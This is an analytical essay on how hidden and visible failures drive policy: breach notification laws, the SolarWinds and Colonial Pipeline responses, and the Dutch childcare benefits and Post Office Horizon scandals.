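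A third study, *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states adopted the laws. Vaaler (2023), in *State Breach Notification Laws Aren't Working. But They Could*, describes an analysis of this kind for 2005 to 2019, based on breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a consumer organisation.

After a new notification law, such a collection includes breaches that companies would previously have kept quiet, which could offset a real decline. So the null result does not show that companies failed to improve, but it makes a large improvement less likely, particularly in the later years, when most states' laws were a decade old.

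### What companies lose, and what they spend

According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), a disclosure law might make companies more careful because they want to protect their reputation and sales and to avoid lawsuits. The paper treats reputation as the main mechanism and calls the laws' effectiveness "far from settled".

Share prices give only weak support to the reputation mechanism. *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?* (Acquisti, Friedman and Telang, 2006) found that a company's market value fell on the day it announced a breach and a little further the next day. The loss then shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Equifax lost far more, but its share price recovered most of the loss within two years. An executive who looked only at share prices could reasonably conclude that a typical breach costs the owners little.

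Companies seldom publish what they spend on security, so direct evidence is scarce. In 2007 the Samuelson Law, Technology & Public Policy Clinic at Berkeley interviewed a small group of chief security officers for *Security Breach Notification Laws: Views from Chief Security Officers*. They said breach notification laws had made the rest of their companies take security more seriously. They had an interest in saying so, since the laws strengthened their case for a larger budget, but they were also in a position to know. The pressure they described would not appear in a share price.

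### When nearly everyone has had a notice

Ablon, Heaton and colleagues (2016) surveyed about 2,000 American adults for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and reported in *Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* that 26 percent remembered getting a breach notice in the previous year. Only 11 percent of those who had ever received one stopped dealing with the company, while 62 percent accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. Most were satisfied with how the company had responded. These responses suggest that most customers do not want to punish the company, which may explain why the fall in share prices is so brief.

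Notices have since become much more common. The *2025 Annual Data Breach Report* (2026) from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that helps victims, reports a survey of 1,040 consumers. Eighty percent had received a notice in the past year, and nearly 40 percent had received between three and five. The two surveys used different samples, so the rise from 26 to 80 percent is only a rough measure, but sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

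People still don't know about most of the breaches that affect them. For *"Now I'm a bit angry"*, Mayer, Zou and colleagues (2021) looked up the email addresses of 413 participants in a public database of breaches and showed each person up to three breaches that had exposed their data. Breaches had affected 73 percent of the participants, and participants had not known about 74 percent of the breaches they were shown.

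Fatigue is only one possible explanation for this. Some participants may have ignored or forgotten a notice, but others probably never got one, since many state laws do not cover a stolen email address on its own. The study's finding about blame may matter more for politics, because people who think a breach is their own fault are unlikely to ask Congress for a law. Participants often attributed the exposure to their own habits, such as using an address on too many sites, and only 14 percent pointed to outside causes such as the company or the hackers.

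*You "Might" Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 breach notices and found most of them hard to read. Companies often wrote that the recipient "may" or "might" be affected, and listed possible precautions without saying which to take first.

Notices also contain less information than they used to. In 2020 nearly every organisation that suffered a breach explained how it had happened, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center. The share that omit this explanation has grown every year since.

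| Period | Breaches and other data compromises | Notices that omit how the attack happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 3,202 | 45 percent |
| 2024 | 3,152 | 65 percent |
| 2025 | 3,322 | 70 percent |
| First half of 2026 | 1,803 | 76 percent |

The centre's annual report called transparency "on life support" (Insurance Journal, 2026). SC Media's *Transparency lacking amid record high data breach incidence* attributes the omissions to differences in state laws and how states apply them. Fear of lawsuits is another plausible cause, because plaintiffs can use a company's admission that it left a known flaw unrepaired as evidence against it.

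The figures for the first half of 2026 come from the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), which also estimates that organisations issued 471 million notices in those six months, more than one for every person in the United States. A single breach, at the education platform Canvas, accounted for 275 million of them, although that figure counts all reported victims, some of whom may live in other countries. James Lee, the centre's president, said that the state laws "simply do not work".

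### Public fatigue and quiet pressure

One interpretation of this record is that repeated notices no longer attract the attention they once did. Birkland suspected that events stop focusing attention when they become frequent, and few harmful events are now as frequent as breach notices. The theft of about 163,000 records from ChoicePoint prompted a national movement for new laws. In 2026 there were more notices than Americans, but a comprehensive privacy law was still very unlikely.

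But the surveys measure what people do with breach letters, not what they want from government. Equifax is also evidence against the simplest version of the fatigue argument, because it came twelve years and thousands of breaches after ChoicePoint and still led to hearings, a resignation and a change in the law. The breach affected nearly half the population, exposed Social Security numbers, and involved a company that most victims could not avoid. Repetition seems to have raised the size a breach must reach to attract national attention.

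The other interpretation is that notices work without public attention, through companies, insurers and regulators. The evidence is strongest for regulators. The largest effect Kesari found came from notifying them, and states acted against Equifax before any federal agency did. The Century Foundation's *Data Protection Federalism* describes state attorneys general as increasingly prominent in data security. Insurers have a motive to demand better security because cyber policies commonly pay for notices and legal claims, but it is harder to establish whether their demands prevent breaches. The small share price effects and the lack of any measured fall in breaches suggest that the pressure on companies is modest.

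The evidence favours a combination of the two interpretations. Individual notices now attract little public attention, but the laws still do some good, mostly where a regulator gets a copy. The copy must contain something the regulator can use. Where the law requires only the customer's letter, officials may know as little as the customers about how the intruder got in.

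## SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline as a hidden breach and a visible one

In December 2020 the US government learned of the SolarWinds breach, in which spies had been inside some of its networks for months. Five months later, a criminal attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast, and drivers queued at petrol stations. The Biden administration, which took office in January 2021, had to respond to both. Its responses help test the plausible hypothesis that officials draft new rules after a hidden breach and get the chance to adopt them after a visible one.

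### How each incident became known

SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells Orion, a program that organisations use to manage their computer networks. Intruders first got into Orion around September 2019 and tested whether they could insert code, according to a New York regulator's investigation summarised in the Belfer Center's *A review of our current cyber incident response*. They inserted malware on February 20, 2020, and between March and June SolarWinds unknowingly sent it to 18,000 customers in routine updates.

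The security company FireEye found the malware after intruders broke into its own network, and told SolarWinds on December 12, 2020. Disclosure came almost ten months after the intruders inserted the malware and about fifteen months after they first gained access. For nearly all that time none of the victims knew, so a duty to report would have made little difference. FireEye reported the campaign voluntarily, according to Breaking Defense's *Senators introduce bill requiring notification of cyber incidents within 24 hours* (2021). State breach laws cover listed kinds of personal data, but these intruders were after government email and files.

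The intruders exploited only a small share of the networks they could have entered. In February 2021 Anne Neuberger, who led the White House response, said they had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Fox (2021) reported in *U.S. still unraveling 'sophisticated' hack of 9 government agencies* that they had complete access to files and email there. Yet in July a senator said that "the bad guys actually got into 18,000 companies" (Congressional Record, 2021). That was the number that had received the update. A hidden breach has no obvious size, so advocates can pick the largest number available.

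People could understand the Colonial Pipeline attack without statistics because fuel ran short and prices jumped. On May 8, 2021, the company announced that it had halted its pipeline because of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The pipeline carried about half of the East Coast's gasoline and jet fuel, according to the public radio station WCLK (2021).

Colonial itself decided to shut down the pipeline. Brandon Wales, then acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), said in the Project for Media and National Security's *Cyber Media Forum* (2021) that the ransomware had disrupted the business network, and that the company had then turned off the pipeline's control systems as a precaution. He added that organisations in every sector suffered such attacks far too often. If Colonial had kept the pipeline running, few people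 outside the company might have heard of the attack.

Part of the Colonial incident was hidden too. When the public learned that the pipeline had stopped, the government did not yet know how the attackers had got in. Wales told Congress that week that CISA was not getting the technical information it needed.

### The responses in order

| Date | Response | Incident that officials cited |
| --- | --- | --- |
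| February 2021 | House hearing | SolarWinds |
| April 15, 2021 | Sanctions on Russia | SolarWinds, along with election interference and other conduct |
| May 12, 2021 | Executive Order 14028 on federal cybersecurity | In the order, only the December 2020 incident; in the fact sheet, SolarWinds, Microsoft Exchange and Colonial |
| May 26, 2021 | Directive requiring pipelines to report incidents | Colonial |
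| July 19, 2021 | Directive requiring pipelines to adopt security measures | A continuing threat to pipelines |
| July 2021 | Senate bill on compulsory incident reporting | SolarWinds and Colonial |
| March 15, 2022 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | Concerns dating from both |

SolarWinds reached the agenda without a visible disaster. The opening statement at the House hearing, published by House Oversight Committee Democrats, focused on who the victims were, including law enforcement and agencies that handle foreign affairs. Congress gave CISA $650 million in the March 2021 pandemic relief law. Wales said the agency had needed more money because of what it saw after SolarWinds and in earlier years.

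The sanctions came three weeks before Colonial shut its pipeline. After the shutdown, Neuberger told NPR (2021) that the administration would try to hold perpetrators accountable, and gave SolarWinds as an example.

### Executive Order 14028

President Biden signed the order four days after Colonial announced the shutdown, so it looked like a reaction to the fuel shortage. Most of it was older. On February 17, The Washington Times (2021) reported that the administration was preparing executive action because of SolarWinds. In late March, Reuters (2021) described a draft that already contained most of the final measures:

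- Software suppliers would have to tell their federal customers about breaches.
- Agencies would have to encrypt data and require more than a password to log in.
- Suppliers of critical programs would have to list the components inside them.
- Suppliers would have to keep more digital records and cooperate with investigators.
- A board of officials and security companies would examine major incidents.

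A National Security Council spokeswoman justified the plan to Reuters by pointing to SolarWinds. "You can't fix what you don't know about," she said.

The order's text supports the same origin. The White House's *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021) refers to only one incident, the "cyber activities" that led the government to set up a coordination group in December 2020, and does not mention Colonial Pipeline. But the public fact sheet, the White House's *President Signs Executive Order Charting New Course to Improve the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2021), lists Colonial beside SolarWinds and a mass attack on Microsoft Exchange email servers. The next day, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the Colonial Pipeline Incident* (2021), Biden called the shutdown an urgent reminder to harden infrastructure and then brought up the order.

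In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Executive Order* (2021), a senior official said staff had been working on the order since about "week two of the administration". When a reporter asked whether the Colonial attack had influenced the order, the official answered that Colonial and SolarWinds had the same causes, and named no provision added because of the pipeline attack.

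The order addresses undetected harm more directly than a breach notification law does. It requires agencies to install software that watches individual computers for intruders, and to keep logs so that investigators can trace what an intruder did. It also directs officials to write contract terms under which technology suppliers must report the most severe incidents within three days of detecting them. The reporting duty depended on changes to the government's purchasing rules, so it did not begin when Biden signed the order.

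The examining board became the Cyber Safety Review Board, modelled on the body that investigates plane crashes. The hidden SolarWinds breach had led to the board's creation, and the order made the breach its first assignment. But the board began with a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and did not investigate SolarWinds.

The order could not have made Colonial report anything, because it used the government's power as a customer and Colonial's pipeline was private infrastructure. "We pushed the authority as far as we could," an official said, according to Good Morning America (2021). Wales said the rest was up to Congress.

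### The pipeline directives

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), best known for airport screening, also oversees pipeline security. *TSA's Pipeline of Cybersecurity Requirements* (Desai and Serafino, 2021) notes that the agency had favoured voluntary cybersecurity standards for pipelines for two decades. The TSA issued compulsory rules 18 days after Colonial's announcement.

TSA's *Security Directive Pipeline-2021-01* (2021) required operators of critical pipelines to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 12 hours of identifying them, name a coordinator whom officials could reach at any time, and compare their practices with TSA's guidelines within 30 days. A directive in July added specific protective measures, a plan for keeping the pipeline running after an attack, and a yearly outside review.

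The May directive mentions only an "ongoing cybersecurity threat", but the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) *Ratification of Security Directive* (2021) states that TSA issued the directive in response to Colonial. DHS is the parent department of both TSA and CISA. TSA could act quickly because the law lets it skip public consultation in an emergency, and because much of the content already existed. Operators had to measure themselves against TSA's own voluntary guidelines from 2018.

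The notice on the July directive also cites two government alerts, one on the ransomware used against Colonial and one on a Chinese campaign of intrusions into gas pipeline companies between 2011 and 2013. Federal agencies knew about those intrusions at the time, but TSA kept its standards voluntary for years afterward. It then abandoned that approach within three weeks of a fuel shortage. Because the regulator and the industry were the same in both cases, this is some of the best evidence here that visibility matters. It isn't conclusive, since ransomware had also become much more common by 2021.

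The directives have outlasted the alarm over Colonial. They were temporary, but the government renewed them in 2024, and DHS (2025) still described them as a response to the attack. The public learns little from them, however, because TSA treats the incident reports as sensitive security information.

### The 2022 reporting act

The bill that preceded the act was planned before the Colonial attack. Federal News Network reported that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had said since the spring that he would introduce it. He did so in July 2021 with Susan Collins and Marco Rubio, and *Senators Collins, Warner, Rubio Introduce Bipartisan Cyber Reporting Legislation*, from Senator Collins' office, called it "in part a response" to SolarWinds and Colonial. Each incident illustrated a different gap, since FireEye had been free to say nothing about SolarWinds, while Colonial had given CISA too little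 information to help other companies.

Collins had already tried to get companies to share such information with a 2012 bill, which failed. In a statement from the Office of Senator Warner (2021), she said she thought the bill would have reduced the damage from later attacks.

Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on March 15, 2022, as part of a large spending law. This was ten months after the fuel shortage and less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) traces the act to concerns after SolarWinds and Colonial, but adds that fear of attacks connected with conflicts such as the invasion made it more urgent. The fuel shortage was therefore at most one of several events that prompted the act.

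The act works as follows:

1. **Incidents.** An organisation that the act covers must report a substantial cyber incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has happened.
2. **Ransoms.** It must report a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.
3. **Enforcement.** CISA can issue a subpoena to an organisation that does not report, and the government can take the matter to court.
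4. **Confidentiality.** The public cannot obtain the reports through freedom-of-information requests, and the government cannot use them as evidence in enforcement actions.

Poireault (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine feature *US*, explains that the confidentiality protects the report itself, but not the underlying incident or anything an organisation hands over under subpoena. Even so, the act differs greatly from the state breach laws and the pollution inventory, which make information public or require it to be sent to the people affected. A confidential report may help CISA warn other companies, but the incident can't become a focusing event unless someone discloses it separately.

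Kesari found that identity theft fell where companies had to notify a state regulator, which gives some reason to expect benefits from reports that the public never reads. The comparison is loose because state regulators can use a breach notice to start an investigation, while Congress deliberately restricted what the government may do with these reports.

The act would have done little about SolarWinds before December 2020. Its 72-hour reporting period begins when an organisation believes it has had an incident, and the customers running the infected update believed that nothing was wrong. If the act covered FireEye, it would at most have required the company to report what it chose to report anyway. In the Colonial case, the act would have required the company to provide information that CISA was asking for while the pipeline was closed.

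None of these duties had taken effect by November 2026, because Congress left it to CISA to define who must report and what counts as an incident. CISA published a proposed rule in April 2024. Poireault cites an estimate that about 316,000 organisations would have to comply, including some hospitals and communications providers that count as small businesses. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope and less overlap with other reporting rules.

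CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 for the final rule, and then a target of May 2026. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still pending on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). More than four and a half years after Biden signed the act, most infrastructure companies could still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

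### Whether hidden breaches supply the draft

The executive order fits the first half of the hypothesis well. SolarWinds gave officials a reason to write it, and the weaknesses they found afterwards determined much of its content. But the evidence that Colonial prompted them to issue it is weak. Bloomberg Government's *Companies Must Report Hacks to U.S. Under Proposed Order* (March 31, 2021) predicted that the order would reach Biden's desk within two weeks. It was overdue when the pipeline closed, but nothing suggests that officials had abandoned it. Colonial brought the order more attention and may have ended the delay.

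The pipeline directives show the reverse pattern. Colonial plainly prompted them, but TSA drafted them from its existing guidance, which owed little to SolarWinds. The reporting act lies somewhere between these cases. Both incidents helped its sponsors argue for it, but a version of the idea had existed for nine years, and the final vote came after a war broke out.

Legal authority and ownership explain the pattern at least as well as visibility does. SolarWinds harmed federal agencies, which a president can order to change without asking Congress. The policymakers were also victims, as California's legislators had been in the Teale intrusion. TSA could act alone after Colonial because Congress had already given it emergency powers. Only the reporting requirement needed a new law binding companies across many industries, and it has taken by far the longest.

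Visibility seems to matter most when a rule would impose costs on private companies that can resist it. SolarWinds, the hidden breach, was enough to bring sanctions, funding and an order to federal agencies. The first new compulsory rules for a private industry came after the Colonial Pipeline attack led to queues for fuel. This claim is narrower than the original hypothesis but fits the full set of 2021 measures better.

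Two incidents can't establish even the narrower claim. The attack on Microsoft Exchange servers and a series of ransomware attacks on hospitals and schools came in the same period and may also have influenced the response. The new administration included officials with backgrounds in cybersecurity, who might have written a similar order without SolarWinds. SolarWinds was also espionage by a foreign state, for which sanctions are a usual response, while Colonial Pipeline was extortion by criminals.

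The incidents that officials cite are also imperfect evidence of what caused a policy. A press office has good reason to mention whatever the public is worried about at the time, which is presumably why the fact sheet mentions Colonial Pipeline when the order itself does not. The drafts dated before the attack are more reliable, because nobody could have written them in response to it.

### The theft of personnel records in 2015

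In June 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that intruders had copied federal employees' personnel files. The number of people affected eventually exceeded 21 million, including people who had undergone background checks for security clearances. American officials suspected China. Like SolarWinds, the breach was hidden espionage against the government, and it caused no visible disruption like the Colonial Pipeline shutdown.

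The government reacted quickly within its own networks by ordering a "cyber sprint", a short campaign in which agencies had to fix a few basic weaknesses. Six years later, a reporter asked Wales why the much longer 2021 order did not copy this approach. That order again demanded encryption and stronger logins, among other things, which suggests that the sprint had not solved the problem.

In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which gives legal protection to companies that voluntarily share information about threats. The hidden breach was more an occasion for passing the law than the source of its draft, because Congress had been debating such bills since at least 2012. Another occasion was the very public attack on Sony Pictures in late 2014, which had already put the subject in the news.

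The 2015 case therefore counts against the idea that only a visible incident can provide the occasion for a law. It is consistent with the narrower claim, since the new law did not require reporting. Business support for the law has lasted. Geller (2026) reported in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that infrastructure associations asked Congress in November 2026 to renew it for another ten years. The compulsory rule was still under review at the White House at the time.

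## Dutch childcare benefits and Post Office Horizon as automated errors found years late

Between 2005 and 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud. British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices between 1999 and 2015, on evidence from faulty accounting software called Horizon. Both governments eventually paid huge amounts of compensation, but they did much less to change the rules on how public bodies may use software.

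### Risk scores and all-or-nothing repayment

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance, and the tax authority checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. Until 2019 the authority treated entitlement as all or nothing. For example, parents might have had to pay €2,000 of a €10,000 annual childcare bill. If they could prove they had paid only €1,500, the authority reclaimed the entire €8,000 benefit rather than an amount proportional to the missing €500. The Council of State upheld this reading of the law in its rulings until October 2019. Many families ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. If officials blamed the debt on intent or gross negligence, the family also could not get a normal repayment plan.

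The checks became harsher after a focusing event in 2013, when Dutch television showed how a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to register in the Netherlands, claim benefits and leave. Parliament demanded action, and the tax authority set up a team called CAF to pursue childminding agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of organising fraud. When the team suspected an agency, the authority could stop benefits for all the agency's customers. The publicised fraud was fairly small, but it helped cause a much larger injustice that came to light only years later.

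The authority introduced its risk classification model in the same year. The model scored how likely each application was to be incorrect, and used whether the applicant had Dutch nationality as a risk factor, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). An official then examined the highest-scoring applications without learning why they had scored high. The model was also self-learning, which Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) defines as changing with experience without a programmer specifying each change. This can create a feedback loop in which officials mostly check foreigners, so most of the errors they find are foreigners' errors, and the model then gives foreigners higher risk scores.

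The model determined whose paperwork an official would examine, but it did not order repayments. The all-or-nothing rule turned any gap in that paperwork into a ruinous debt. A family with the same gap but a low score might never have heard about it.

Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, has published odds ratios for several of the authority's procedures. Each ratio divides the odds that a procedure affected a benefit recipient of foreign descent by the odds for other recipients, so 1 would mean no difference.

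| Procedure | 2014 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection by the risk classification model | 8.39 | 5.74 |
| Selection as a large, high-risk claim | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| Investigation by the CAF team | 16.10 | not available |
| Finding of intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |
| Entry on the authority's fraud blacklist | 5.25 | 3.90 |

These ratios don't separate the effect of nationality from the effects of related factors, such as income or the choice of childminding agency. But both the model and much of what officials did without it were discriminatory, and the highest ratio was for CAF, a team of people.

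### How the Dutch families found each other

The authority's letters often failed to explain which document was missing. Parents who asked for their files sometimes received almost completely blacked-out pages. Nobody outside the authority knew that the model used nationality. A parent who received a demand for €30,000 could easily conclude that they had made a mistake on the forms. The courts kept siding with the authority, so a lawyer who saw only one such case had little reason to think otherwise.

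The first victims in a position to compare their cases were there because CAF had targeted them together. In Eindhoven, the authority stopped the benefits of some 300 families who used the same childminding agency. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, began challenging these decisions in 2014 and saw that the authority was treating all the families the same way. The national ombudsman investigated and in 2017 recommended compensation.

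Two persistent members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, then pursued the case, as did journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws. It gained national attention in September 2018. Menno Snel, the junior finance minister responsible, resigned in December 2019.

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote a memo concluding that the authority had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the memo became public only in 2020. That December, a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, the tax authority, parliament and the courts in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*.

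The government resigned on January 15, 2021. It lost less by resigning than it might seem, because an election was already due in March. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats.

### Compensation in the Netherlands

Palmen is now the minister in charge of compensating the parents. In October 2026 she hoped to finish by the end of 2027, but thousands of objections were unresolved and the budget was approaching €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reported that the government would probably miss this target and that each year of delay would cost about €200 million.

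The slowest part is compensation for further damage, such as illness or a lost home. Parents can file a claim on the finance ministry's website and may get an offer within a month, or they can tell their story to the foundation SGH, which takes about three times as long. Four in five choose the foundation. It settles about 300 cases a month and would need to settle at least 675 to meet the target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). Parents may prefer the foundation because the state once accused them of fraud over a form and they are reluctant to fill in another. A bill the government sent to parliament in October would set out the steps and deadlines more clearly (Enneking, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*, 2026).

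The state has also compensated many people it probably did not wrong. It pays recognised victims at least €30,000, a flat sum meant to spare them another dispute over paperwork. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper *NRC* that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). Their payments would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases delayed help for the real victims. The ministry will not ask for the money back.

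The figure of 20,000 comes from insiders rather than an audit, but it shows how hard it is to count the victims of a silent failure years later. The authority had not recorded which parents it treated unjustly, because at the time it did not consider the treatment unjust.

### Dutch rules for algorithms

The scandal also led to changes in the supervision of algorithms, though on a much smaller scale:

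- **Fines.** The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in December 2021 for its use of nationality data, and €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. Together they amount to about one two-thousandth of the compensation budget, and one part of the state was paying another.
- **A public register.** In December 2022 the government opened a website where public bodies describe the algorithms they use. It began without a legal duty to register. Privacy-Web's *Amnesty overheid doet te weinig tegen etnisch profileren door algoritmes* reports that Amnesty wants registration to be compulsory for algorithms that select people for fraud checks.
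- **A coordinating supervisor.** Since January 2023 a department of the data protection authority has coordinated the work of the regulators that deal with algorithms. It does not approve algorithms before agencies use them.
- **The EU AI Act.** The European Commission proposed this law in April 2021, after more than a year of preparation, so the Dutch scandal was not its origin. But campaigners and members of the European Parliament used the scandal as an example while negotiating it. The final act treats systems that judge eligibility for public benefits as high-risk, and requires public bodies to assess the effect on people's rights before using them. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest.

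A register could help most with the problem that kept the families apart. If one had existed in 2014 and had honestly listed the model's risk factors, González Pérez or a journalist could have found out that it used nationality without needing a leak. A voluntary register is less likely to reveal such facts, since agencies have the most reason to leave out what would embarrass them.

The Dutch student finance agency kept using a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents until 2023, more than two years after the government had resigned over childcare benefits. The profile selected students with a migration background far more often than others. *Profiled without protection* (2024), Amnesty International's report on this algorithm, criticizes unregulated risk profiling and the lack of proactive oversight. In May 2026 a commission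 again urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality*.

### Horizon and the missing money

In Britain, subpostmasters run local post office branches as self-employed contractors. From 1999, the state-owned Post Office made them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. Bugs in Horizon could show a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the difference. Some paid from their savings, and others faced prosecution for theft or false accounting.

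English law allows an organisation to bring its own criminal prosecutions, and the Post Office prosecuted about 700 of the cases that ended in conviction. In these cases it was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. Many subpostmasters remember calling its helpline and hearing that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon.

A change in the law of evidence made these cases easier to win. Before 2000, prosecutors had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, consulted on changing this rule. The Post Office argued that the existing rule could make prosecutions fail on technical grounds. It "got its way," as the Law Gazette puts it. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the requirement ended in 2000, while Horizon was being rolled out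 to branches.

Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable. But a subpostmaster had only a screen and a till, while Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records of Horizon's faults.

### Fifteen years of findings and four evenings of television

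Unlike the Dutch scandal, the Horizon scandal stayed in public view for years with only a limited political effect.

| Date | What became public | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | The magazine *Computer Weekly* tells the stories of seven subpostmasters | The Post Office continues to prosecute |
| 2013 | Forensic accountants hired by the Post Office report faults in Horizon | Prosecutions dwindle, but the convictions stand |
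| December 2019 | The High Court finds bugs that could cause shortfalls | A £57.75 million settlement, most of which goes on legal costs |
| April 2021 | The Court of Appeal quashes 39 convictions | A public inquiry gains the power to compel witnesses |
| January 2024 | ITV broadcasts *Mr Bates vs The Post Office* | The government promises a law within a week |
| May 2024 | Parliament passes the law | Hundreds of people are cleared at once |

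Alan Bates, the subpostmaster in the drama's title, lost his branch in 2003 over a false shortfall. He looked for others in the same position and founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance in 2009. A court did not rule on the software until ten years later, after 555 claimants sued, and each convicted person still had to appeal individually. Global Relay's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence* put the number of overturned convictions at 86, fewer than one in ten. *Computer Weekly* had published scores of articles by then.

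ITV showed the drama's four episodes from January 1 to January 4, 2024. The act quashing convictions became law on May 24, 141 days after the last episode. Parliament does not normally overturn court verdicts.

The drama added almost no new facts about Horizon, but it gave millions of people the known facts in the same week, so ministers, reporters and voters were all talking about them at once. In Birkland's terms, this was the simultaneity that the slow series of articles and judgments had lacked. The general election expected that year must have helped too. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak called it two days before the act passed, and Parliament finished the bill in the rush of business before it closed.

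The drama probably would not have had this effect in 2014, when the Post Office would have disputed the script. By 2024 the High Court had ruled on the software, the Court of Appeal had quashed dozens of convictions, and the public inquiry had spent almost two years hearing evidence, so the Post Office could no longer plausibly say that Horizon was sound.

Compensation has been slower than exoneration. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) describes a slow, adversarial claims process and blames it largely on the Post Office's approach. In June 2026 a parliamentary committee told ministers to clear the remaining claims in one of the main schemes by the end of the year and asked Fujitsu for an immediate interim payment, according to Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year*.

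### The presumption about computers

In November 2020, well before the drama, a group of lawyers and computer scientists sent the Ministry of Justice a proposal to change the law of evidence, which the ministry had requested, according to IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). Global Relay's *Law on computer evidence must change* reports that the ministry said in 2022 it had no plans to review the presumption.

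Attention to the drama revived the idea. In January 2024 the computing institute BCS called for an end to the presumption, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Call for review 'computer-is-always-right' law*. On January 21, 2025, the ministry asked for evidence on how the law might change. It wanted a reform that would also suit the growing use of AI, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The consultation closed that April.

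Eleven months later, the government had still not proposed a new law. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have let courts admit computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment on March 10, 2026, after the minister, Baroness Levitt, indicated that she preferred to address the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases are run (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

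The bill became law on April 29. The next amendments to the Criminal Procedure Rules, Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), were made in June and are mostly in force from October. They cover domestic abuse and private prosecutors' costs, among other subjects, but contain nothing on computer evidence. More than two years after the drama, the presumption had not changed.

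The government has reason to be careful, because prosecutors use digital evidence in almost every kind of case, from speeding to rape, and the ministry has warned that having to prove every device worked could slow trials. But Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing supporter of the subpostmasters, pointed out that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their criminal courts still function. A narrower reform could also exempt ordinary items such as text messages and apply only to records that software generates itself, a distinction the ministry's consultation raised.

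### A group, a document and a story

In both countries, the public came to see scattered complaints as one problem once the victims had an organised group, a document that the authorities could not dismiss, and a story about particular people. The Eindhoven families had a shared lawyer and Palmen's memo, and parents spoke to reporters and politicians. The subpostmasters had Bates's alliance, the 2019 judgment and eventually the television drama.

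In both cases, the people affected formed a group before the error was documented. The group mattered because one subpostmaster with a shortfall looks like a thief or a poor bookkeeper, but 555 with shortfalls on the same software suggest that the software is at fault. Bates's group also made the High Court's judgment on Horizon possible, because it could find funding for a large lawsuit that no single subpostmaster could have afforded.

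The order of events also suggests that the story matters less for establishing the facts than for getting politicians to act on them. Seven subpostmasters told their stories in 2009 to little effect, when no court judgment supported them and their readers were mostly computer professionals. But a hit drama isn't essential, since the Dutch government resigned without one, after two members of parliament used their right to question ministers and a formal inquiry followed.

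Two successful cases can't show how often groups with all these ingredients fail. They also leave out errors that never became public because the victims never met, which may be common with biased models. The Eindhoven parents used the same childcare agency and the subpostmasters all ran branches for the Post Office, but people wrongly rejected by a lender's model have no comparable way to find each other.

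### Scandals about officials

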